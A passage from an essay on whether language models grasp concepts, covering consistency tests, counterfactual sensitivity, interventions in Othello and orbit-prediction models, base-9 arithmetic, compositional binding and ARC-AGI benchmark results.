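| A property that the concept has | 0.77 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A list of true examples | 0.60 |

On average, the ten models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.2, were mostly consistent when they gave a single valid example of a concept, but noticeably less so when they listed several. These results don't show an improvement on the potemkin rates, because the two studies measure different things. The model itself also identified the concept each question relied on, which may have favored concepts it handles well.

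Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat them, even after accounting for performance on ordinary benchmarks. They call this the *consistency dilemma*. It is a problem for developers who use a model to check its own work, because a model with a stable misconception will mark its own mistakes as correct.

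The two kinds of failure have different implications for grasp. Burge's patient, who thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh, would do well on a consistency test, because he would offer "arthritis in the thigh" as an example and later confirm it. His concept of arthritis is faulty, but he uses the same one throughout. A model that rejects its own example might not be using any single concept.

The experiments on internal representations could help tell these cases apart. Researchers could swap "haiku" for "limerick" inside a model while it defines the form, while it judges a poem and while it writes one. If the same swap changed all three, the tasks would share a representation, and the errors would probably come from elsewhere, such as counting syllables. If it changed the definition but not the judgement, the model would be in a similar situation to the Spanish passage, with one state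 for talking about haikus and another for dealing with them.

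## Sensitivity to how things would have been different

Replacing a model's internal representation of "haiku" with its representation of "limerick" tests *feature dependence*, which is whether the model's answers would have been different if one of its internal states had been different. Accounts of understanding usually require *counterfactual sensitivity* instead, which is the ability to work out how the world would have been different if some fact about it had been different. People describe both as counterfactual, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as evidence for the other.

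### Questions about what would have happened

The philosopher James Woodward thinks that we explain something by showing how it would have been different in other conditions. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses the example of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire:

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. We could find the strength of the actual field by measuring it, but the formula also implies that the field would be twice as strong if the wire had twice the charge, and half as strong at twice the distance. With the law behind the formula, we can work out what the field would be if we bent the wire into a circle or replaced it with a charged sphere. We can also see that a copper wire and an iron wire with the same charge would produce the same field. For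 Woodward, being able to answer a range of such what-if questions is necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

According to Chen and colleagues, Woodward thinks that talk of "grasping" how things are connected is just talk of the ability to answer questions about how things would have been different. Alison Hills says something similar about understanding why something is so. A child may correctly believe that a bridge is swaying because of the wind, since her father told her so. But if she has no idea what the bridge would do on a calm day, she lacks what Hills calls control over the relationship between the reason and what it explains.

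Some "what if" questions are misleading. A falling barometer often comes before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. So in a sense, there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent one. Woodward therefore considers only changes made by an *intervention*, which must alter one variable in such a way that any effect on the outcome goes through that variable.

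Judea Pearl's notation expresses this difference. The probability of a storm given that the needle is low, P(storm | low needle), is high. The probability of a storm given that somebody has set the needle low by hand, P(storm | do(low needle)), is no higher than on any other day. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) suggests that a system with causal understanding would have to get probabilities of the second kind right.

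### A model that depends on a feature and gets the world wrong

Suppose a language model trained on ships' logs has a feature for falling barometers that makes it more likely to predict a storm. If researchers remove the feature, the model stops predicting storms after falling barometers, and if they amplify the feature, the model predicts storms in fine weather. These results are good evidence of feature dependence.

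Now the model reads that the ship's boy has opened the barometer and pushed the needle down with a screwdriver. If it predicts a storm by evening, it has confused a sign of bad weather with a cause of it. Removing and raising the feature could have given exactly the same results in a model that knows about air pressure and doesn't make this mistake. LOOK-UP is an even simpler case, since its answers depend on its detectors but it has no detector for a new time.

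A model can also be counterfactually sensitive without depending on the feature that researchers test. If it stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may not change its answers.

Woodward's definition of an intervention is also a useful standard for experiments on features. Clamping a feature to a value so extreme that it activates other features isn't an intervention on that feature in his sense, because the clamp also changes the output through those other features.

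### Joining the two tests

Researchers can test both things at once by changing an internal variable and checking whether everything that ought to follow does. Yetman recommends a version of this test, much like the one with "apple" and "apples", for finding out what a state represents. A test of grasp should check many consequences, as well as things that ought to stay the same.

The experiment that swapped Texas for California in a prompt about Dallas checked one consequence, the state capital. A fuller test would also check the governor and the time zone, which should change, and the year Kennedy was shot, which presumably shouldn't. But some questions have no clear right answer, such as whether Dallas would still have a football team called the Cowboys if it were in California. In a board game or a simple physical system, the rules determine what follows from a change, which is why much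 of the best evidence comes from models trained on these.

### The Othello studies

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A single move can change many squares, so determining the position from a list of moves requires working through the list.

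In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It was trained to predict the next move from the sequence of squares played so far, with no description of the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Another model was trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

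The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white using only the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong on about 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. When trained on the activations of a network with random weights, probes with a hidden layer were wrong on about 26% of squares, so they weren't simply computing the board state themselves.

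For the most important test, the team chose a disc and adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified it as the opposite color. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations alone. On boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, respectively.

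This experiment combines the two tests almost ideally. The team changed a variable inside the model, and the model's predictions changed almost entirely as the rules require. Changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal but leaves many as they were, so the experiment also tests whether predictions stay the same when they should. And the model can't have copied its answers for impossible boards from any game.

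Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the linear probes had done badly because they classified discs as black or white, while the model represents each disc as belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent. This lets the model use the same procedure for both sides. Linear probes that used these categories classified more than 99% of squares correctly in the later layers, and researchers could change a disc's owner in the model's representation by pushing the activations along a direction.

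Chen and colleagues treat the Othello work as evidence that the model understands the world of Othello, at least on a model-based account. They contrast this model with a system trained on taxi routes, which predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. Forcing such a system to take a detour is a natural test of counterfactual sensitivity, and models trained on efficient routes often failed it.

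### Predicting orbits without forces

Kepler could predict the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses, but he could not use ellipses to predict tides or the paths of cannonballs. Newton's law of gravity applied to all three. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They reasoned that a model that had learned the law should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on it, such as predicting gravitational forces.

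They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. By Newton's law the size of the force is

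F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions were poor.

The team repeated this for the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the predictions in each of five random samples. It found a different formula each time, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. For comparison, the team gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that looks up the two most similar examples. From that method's predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

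Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same model, so any simple law in its predictions, even a false one, should have appeared in all of them. It seems more likely that there was no simple law to find and that the search was fitting noise.

Another problem is that a planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its path. Its acceleration is G m₁ / r², where m₁ is the mass of the sun, so a heavy planet and a light one can have the same coordinates throughout, although the force on the heavy one is larger. Nobody could work out the force from the coordinates alone. The team allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training, but the comparison method was given the masses from the start.

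But this can't be the whole explanation. For our own solar system, the team rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should be possible to infer from the bodies' motion. The formula was then F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

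The team also tested models trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, training on Othello hadn't helped.

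But other results in the same study point the other way. When the new task was to say which color had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Random labels are an odd thing to learn, and a model that learns them poorly might still be able to use the board for any sensible task.

Vafa and colleagues also trained models of another type to reconstruct the board, and found that the reconstructions often had mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They conclude that the model often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because their test was also about legal moves. The board inside the model may be real but useful only for the task that produced it.

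### Kepler, Newton and the length of the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result on how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this properly. The best direction Liu and colleagues found for tracking position in the trained model had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that doesn't accurately represent its distance from the sun will not learn a force that depends on that distance.

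Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. When a model was given the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. When it was given just two positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse less well. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions.

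It isn't very surprising that a model with two positions encodes the force. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next = 2 r_now − r_before + a (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. The model already has the two positions, so a is the only thing left to calculate.

The difference between the two models should still matter for counterfactual questions. Suppose something hits the planet halfway through and pushes it onto a new orbit. A model that looks at two positions should follow the new orbit almost at once. One that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would presumably make wrong predictions for a while, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit. But both models, even the Newtonian one, would fail if the sun suddenly became twice as heavy, a case Newton could have handled. Every simulated sun had the same mass,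 so neither model could learn how a heavier one would affect the planet.

Liu and colleagues also used only linear probes, which can find information about force but can't show that the model uses it. So their study explains why the earlier model failed, but doesn't show that the new one would pass the same test. In a study summarized by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, researchers did intervene on a model that predicted the motion of a simpler system, a harmonic oscillator (such as a weight on a spring). When they altered the model's internal version of a quantity used to calculate the motion, its predictions shifted in the direction the formula implied.

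### Addition in base 9

Models trained only on games or orbits are much simpler than commercial language models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a well-known 2023 study of commercial models, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind each of eleven kinds of task that the models did well on. One task involved chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and another involved programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

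Their simplest example is 27 + 62. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, which is nine times nine and so is written 100 in base 9. The habitual answer, 89, isn't a valid number in base 9, which has no digit 9.

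GPT-4, then the leading model, was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in other bases. Across the eleven tasks, GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the changed assumption but clearly worse than under the normal one. The team also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the change, and GPT-4 mostly had. Asking the models to reason step by step usually helped but didn't close the gap.

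Leading models since late 2024 often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Base-9 addition should be easy for them, since it takes only a few written steps and the published example is probably in their training data by now. They have had more trouble when the rules change without warning and they have to detect the change themselves. In 2025, Kai Yan and colleagues altered a phrase in elementary school problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied, and found that performance could fall by 60%, even for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

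Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of their force test to three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the others. They didn't tell the models that the outcomes were forces. If the outcomes are gravitational forces, the outcome multiplied by the squared distance should be the same everywhere. In the published example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is about 0.0000291 and the squared distance is about 728, which gives a product of 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, the outcome should therefore be 0.0212 / 657, or about 0.0000323.

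Most of the models' predictions were poor, although all three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. They resemble the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it. The experiment used only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

### What a failure shows

A model that answers 89 may still understand addition. Many people who add well would struggle in base 9, at least without a pencil, and nobody says that they don't understand addition. Chen and colleagues warn that poor performance can hide an ability that would show up under other conditions.

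How well people reason can depend heavily on whether the subject is familiar. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and had to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only about one person in ten gives the right answer, A and 7. Richard Griggs and James Cox posed a problem with the same logical form, asking people which drinkers to check to enforce a minimum drinking age, and about three quarters got it right.

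A lower score on an unfamiliar version of a task is weak evidence against understanding, and the score can even be evidence for it. Guessing will almost never give the right answer to a sum in base 9, so a model that was right 40% of the time would have to be using some method that works outside base 10, though unreliably. The gap between that score and its score on base 10 sums would suggest that some of its success in base 10 depends on familiarity.

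The mistakes are often more informative than the score. Someone who answers 80 to 27 + 62 in base 9 knows what base 9 is but forgot to carry, while someone who answers 89 has just added in base 10. If a model mostly makes the second kind of mistake, even though it can count correctly in base 9, it has the information but doesn't use it when it adds. On Hills's view this is a failure of understanding, because the model doesn't have control of the relationship. Most adults would also do much better with more time and an explanation of the rule, so a fair comparison would give models the same help.

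Freeborn thinks that neural networks often have real but *fractured* understanding: it works in some areas, but no small set of principles connects them. At minimum, he would require a system to make roughly the same prediction when only irrelevant details change. Many of Wason's subjects would fail that test, since the logic is the same whether the problem is about drinkers or cards. If their understanding of "if" is real, fracture alone can't show that a model lacks understanding.

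## Use of a concept in new combinations

In 2023, GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 and add in base 10, but it often failed to combine the two and add in base 9. Many philosophers think that being able to combine concepts like this is part of having them. On their view, someone who can use a concept only in thoughts she has had before may simply have memorized those thoughts.

### The generality constraint and systematicity

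Gareth Evans turned this idea into a requirement in 1982. According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris must also be able to think that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris, even if they don't believe it or see any point in thinking it.

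According to Evans, thinking that the bridge is orange takes two abilities, one for thinking about the bridge and one for thinking of things as orange. If the second ability worked only for the bridge, there would be no reason to count it as separate. The "orange" in the thought would be like the "cat" in "catalog", which looks like a word but adds nothing to the meaning.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed in 1988 that both language and thought have a related property, which they called *systematicity*. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example that any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, might know only one of these sentences. Evans's constraint concerns what it takes to have a concept at all, while Fodor and Pylyshyn presented systematicity as a fact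 about how minds work, which a theory of the mind has to explain.

The usual explanation is *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how the grammar combines them. A program that stores the two sentences as strings of symbols uses the same three symbols in a different order, so if it can build one, it can build the other. Neural networks have no such symbols built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a classical symbol system.

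The second possibility is compatible with the claim that language models have concepts, though it would disappoint anyone who hoped that networks would provide a new theory of the mind. If training turned a model into a symbol system of that kind, Fodor would have had one fewer reason to deny that the model thinks.

### Nonsense and partial generality

Unrestricted, the constraint implies that anyone who can think that Caesar was Roman and that 7 is a prime number can also think that Caesar is a prime number. Evans wanted to avoid this, so he limited the constraint to combinations that make sense. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued against this restriction in 2004. If Caesar is a prime number, it follows that he isn't divisible by four, and someone who sees this has apparently understood the sentence. Macbeth's line that life is but a walking shadow is just as absurd when taken literally,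 but audiences can interpret it as a metaphor because they can work out what follows from it. Camp also sees no good reason to deny that such sentences are true or false, and "Caesar is a prime number" does seem to be false.

Other philosophers think that these sentences mean nothing, in which case there is no thought for anyone to fail to grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* mentions syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations of what is wrong with them. The pragmatic kind fits Camp's view best, because it allows a sentence to have a meaning even if nobody would have a reason to say it.

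This dispute affects which failures count against a language model. If a model can reason about the Eiffel Tower being orange but not about Caesar being a prime number, it violates Camp's version of the constraint but not Evans's. It would be harsh to conclude that such a model has no concept of a prime number, even if Camp is right that "Caesar is a prime number" is meaningful.

People aren't completely general either. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical and contains only familiar words, but most people can't work out what it means without writing it down. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of Evans's constraint and for a weaker one. Peter Carruthers, who thinks that bees have concepts, requires only that each concept combine with some others. Bees can signal the direction and distance of nectar, water or a nest site, so they can recombine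 a few things, though far fewer than people can. The constraint has many interpretations, and *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments go wrong when they appeal to it without specifying one.

Satisfying the constraint seems to be a matter of degree, but the degree can't just be the number of combinations a thinker manages. Twenty names and twenty predicates make 400 simple sentences. Someone who can think the thoughts expressed by 390 of them surely has the concepts, but a look-up table could contain all 400 as unrelated entries. Evans wanted one ability to explain a person's success with every sentence about the bridge. To tell whether a language model has a similar ability, we have to know whether it builds its representations of the 400 sentences from 40 reusable parts.

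### Why a list of features is not enough

Suppose that an activation vector represents a red square and a blue circle by means of four features, all equally active:

x = red + square + blue + circle

For a blue square and a red circle, the sum is

x = blue + square + red + circle

The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so both scenes produce the same vector, and later layers cannot recover which shape was red. Researchers who look at a list of active features can also see only that the model has detected red, blue, a square and a circle, not which color it has assigned to which shape.

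Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called *binding*, and people sometimes get it wrong too. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found in 1982 that people who see several colored shapes for a fraction of a second may confidently report seeing one shape in the color of another.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) raises the same problem for order. A network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7 can't store it as an unordered collection of a 2, a 1 and a 7, because 2, 7, 1 would then be stored the same way.

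Language models avoid some of this difficulty because they have a separate activation vector for each token. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" can take in information from "red", and the vector at "circle" can take in information from "blue". But the model often has to gather the content of a whole sentence at one position, for example when producing the next word. A plain sum isn't enough in that case.

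### Nine features or six

The simplest solution is to have a separate feature for every combination. The sum of a red-square feature and a blue-circle feature differs from the sum of a blue-square feature and a red-circle feature, so the model no longer confuses the two scenes.

With three colors and three shapes, having a separate feature for each combination takes nine features instead of six. With ten colors and ten shapes it takes 100 instead of 20, and if the objects also come in ten sizes, it takes 1,000 instead of 30. Zhang and McCoy point out that a separate concept for every word in every grammatical position would require far too many concepts. The model would also lose the benefit of a concept of red, because nothing it learned about red squares would automatically apply to red circles.

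Researchers can't tell which method a model uses by counting the features in an SAE. As with absorption, the training loss is lower with one combined feature than with two separate ones, so a large enough SAE will tend to learn a feature for each of the nine combinations even if the model itself has six reusable parts.

Finding six SAE features that each detect one property doesn't settle the question either, since such features often can't be steered separately. A more direct test is to leave a combination out of training. A model that has seen green things and triangles, but never a green triangle, should still be able to handle one if it has reusable parts.

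### Fillers and roles

There is a way to have reusable parts without losing track of what goes with what. Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1990, partly in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It represents each item as a *filler* in a *role*. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the fillers are the digits and the roles are the positions. In a sentence, the fillers could be words and the roles could be subject, verb and object. The representation of the whole is

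h = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_n ⊗ r_n

where f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i is the vector for its role. The *tensor product* f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r and arranges the results in a grid, with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r.

In the case of the red square, we can use the colors as fillers and the shapes as roles. Let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1), and in a separate space for roles, let square be (1, 0) and circle be (0, 1). The two scenes that had the same sum before now have different ones:

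| Scene | Sum of products | First row of grid | Second row of grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To find out the color of the square, one multiplies the grid by a vector that picks out the square role, which is called *unbinding*. In general, if the vector u_j gives 1 when multiplied by the role r_j and 0 when multiplied by every other role, then

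h u_j = f_j

For the square role, u is (1, 0). Multiplying the first grid by u gives (1, 0), which is red, and multiplying the second grid by u gives (0, 1), which is blue. Such a vector exists for each role as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

This version fails if the scene has a red square and a blue square, because unbinding "square" then gives red + blue. It is safer to use the objects themselves as the roles, so the original scene becomes (red + square) ⊗ object 1 + (blue + circle) ⊗ object 2. In both versions, red has the same vector wherever it appears, so a model could represent all nine combinations with six parts.

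A filler with 1,000 entries and a role with 100 would give a grid of 100,000 numbers, many more than a typical activation vector has. Zhang and McCoy therefore hypothesize that activations are compressed versions of such grids. They tested this by training an auxiliary network to reproduce a model's activations from a list of fillers and roles, using only the formula above, a linear compression and a constant offset.

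In small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, replacing the network's own encoding with the approximation still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time. Tests on larger models used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The approximation accounted for over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce a single vector for a sentence, and for more than 60% in the three language models, including OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B.

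### Features with parts

Zhang and McCoy also show how to derive the features of an SAE from this formula. If H is the grid after one has undone the compression, the feature for filler f in role j has the activation

a = f · (H u_j)

before the SAE's nonlinear step. It unbinds role j and measures how far the result lies along f. The feature for "actor" as subject and the feature for "actor" as object therefore share the vector for "actor" and differ only in u. In an ordinary SAE, they would be two numbered directions with no visible connection.

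Features built this way reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. In about 95% to nearly 100% of comparisons, they were more active on sentences that contained the right word in the right role than on other sentences. Ordinary SAEs scored between 73% and 98% on this measure, but they weren't given a list of concepts, as the constructed features were. The comparison shows that features which look separate may have parts in common, but not that tensor products are a better way to find features.

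To check that the model uses this structure, Zhang and McCoy gave it prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "actor". Standard activation patching copies activations from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the difference between the two words in the subject role and applied it as an edit. Across layers and positions, the calculated edits had almost exactly the same effects as the copied activations, with correlations above 0.999.

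In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to Smolensky that the parts of a tensor product aren't really present as separate items, so they can't cause anything. The patching result at least partly answers this objection, because changing only the term for the subject changes the output as it should.

But these results are weaker evidence for reusable parts than they seem. In the patching experiments, the filler vectors had 128 dimensions and there were only 82 different words, so the auxiliary network could have fitted the activations just as well even if the model's vectors for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object were unrelated. The key evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in which Zhang and McCoy withheld some pairs of fillers and roles from the auxiliary network's training. The approximation still worked for those pairs, which it couldn't have done if a word's vectors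 in different roles were unrelated. However, all the sentences had the same simple structure and the researchers specified the roles by hand, so it is unclear how far this extends to ordinary text.

### Identifier vectors

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found another binding mechanism in language models in 2023. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model adds one identifier vector to its activations for Alice and France, and a different one to its activations for Bob and Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model can find the country whose identifier matches his. Millière and Buckner describe these *binding IDs* as abstract, because they indicate which things belong together and aren't specific to people or countries.

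Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the identifiers of the two people. The model then tended to give each person the other's city. When they also swapped the identifiers of the two countries, the answers were right again. These results would be surprising if the model had stored "Alice lives in Paris" as a single item.

For the colored shapes, the model would store red + ID 1 and square + ID 1 at two positions, and blue + ID 2 and circle + ID 2 at two others. This works only because the positions are separate. If the model added all four vectors together, a red square with a blue circle would give the same sum as a blue square with a red circle, because both sums contain each color and shape once and each identifier twice. Adding identifiers can bind concepts across several vectors, but binding them within a single vector takes something like multiplication.

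Both mechanisms let a model combine things it has never encountered together, because it can attach any identifier to any property and put any filler in any role. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether this makes the model a classical symbol system. The mechanisms also don't quite answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a mind *must* be systematic, since a network that can learn to bind could also have learned not to. However, training on prediction favors binding whenever the texts contain many combinations, and this may be enough to explain why a model becomes systematic.

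### Tests with new combinations

It is hard to tell from a conversation with a commercial model whether it can handle new combinations, because its training text contains nearly every kind of sentence. Researchers therefore train smaller models on artificial data that omits certain combinations. In a test of *lexical generalization*, for example, a word may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. In a test of *structural generalization*, the model has to handle sentence structures that were absent from training, such as phrases nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

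Standard transformers are almost perfect at the lexical kind, according to Millière and Buckner, but a 2022 study found that they failed almost completely at the structural kind. Later work traced much of this failure to quirks in the notation the models had to use for their answers. The models did considerably better when researchers changed the notation without changing its meaning.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known positive result in 2023. They used small invented languages. In one, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, and "dax fep" means three red circles. Most people can guess that "lug fep" means three blue circles. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of such languages, each with different rules, so that it had to learn to work out a new language from a few examples. It became about as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

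Critics replied that the model wasn't really systematic. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which the model failed on trivial variations, was sensitive to which label went with which meaning, and couldn't repeat things more often than its training languages had required. The first two failures are more damaging than the third, because any other word should work as well as a variable like "lug". But people make unsystematic mistakes too, so whether the model passed depends partly on whether one compares it with an ideal symbol system or with Lake and Baroni's human subjects.

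### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Much stronger models are now tested on unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation ARC Prize introduced one such test, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that, for each puzzle, at least two people without special training found the solution. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce the risk that a model has already encountered the answers.

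These puzzles test recombination less cleanly than the artificial languages do, because nobody controls what the models were trained on. But they rely on very basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, and most of the difficulty comes from how a puzzle combines them.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds and what the goal is, and then plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, achieved best scores on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game, and these two differ in what the model can retain from earlier moves.

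With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and a compressed version of the conversation when this gets too long. The difference is large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
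| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled once it could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

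Astra's lower score therefore probably reflects the loss of earlier work more than an inability to understand the games. Most people would also do worse if they forgot everything between moves except their notes. But the Standard score is still meaningful, because deciding what to write down depends partly on understanding what is important in the game. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone.

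With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. A system that found the solutions by trying everything would have needed many more actions. On an ability-based account, this is good evidence that Astra can combine familiar ideas in new ways, at least in games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize emphasizes that the real world is more complicated and open-ended than its games, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

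On a model-based account, it matters how Astra solved the games, and the most suggestive evidence of this is in its notes. One of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors that identify parts of a mechanism. The notation applies different operations to the same part and could just as easily apply the same operation to different parts, which is the kind of structure Evans and Fodor had in mind. In another setup, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote separate programs for finding its way through a maze, for combat and for moving patrols.

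Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, considers this a vindication. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also says that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works. Structured notes don't show that the activations behind them have the same structure. Astra might bind operations to objects internally, using tensor products or identifiers, and then write down the result. It might also do much of the binding in the notes themselves, as people do when they use written algebra to solve a problem they couldn't solve in their heads.

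The high scores with the Provider Adapter aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because that harness retains reasoning that ARC Prize can't inspect. To decide between them, researchers would have to change the model's representation of a single part or operation and see whether its plan changed only where it should. They can't do this without access to Astra's activations, but they can do it with smaller models and simpler tasks, especially tasks where they can list every combination and its right answer.

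## Addition as a test case

Addition modulo 113 is one of these tasks. The count starts again at 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 makes 13. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one. They have also worked out in detail how some networks compute the answer, which nobody has managed for anything as complicated as the concept of a bridge.

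### From memorizing to calculating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as we would expect from a look-up table. The team kept training it on the same 3,800 or so sums, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the other 8,900 rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

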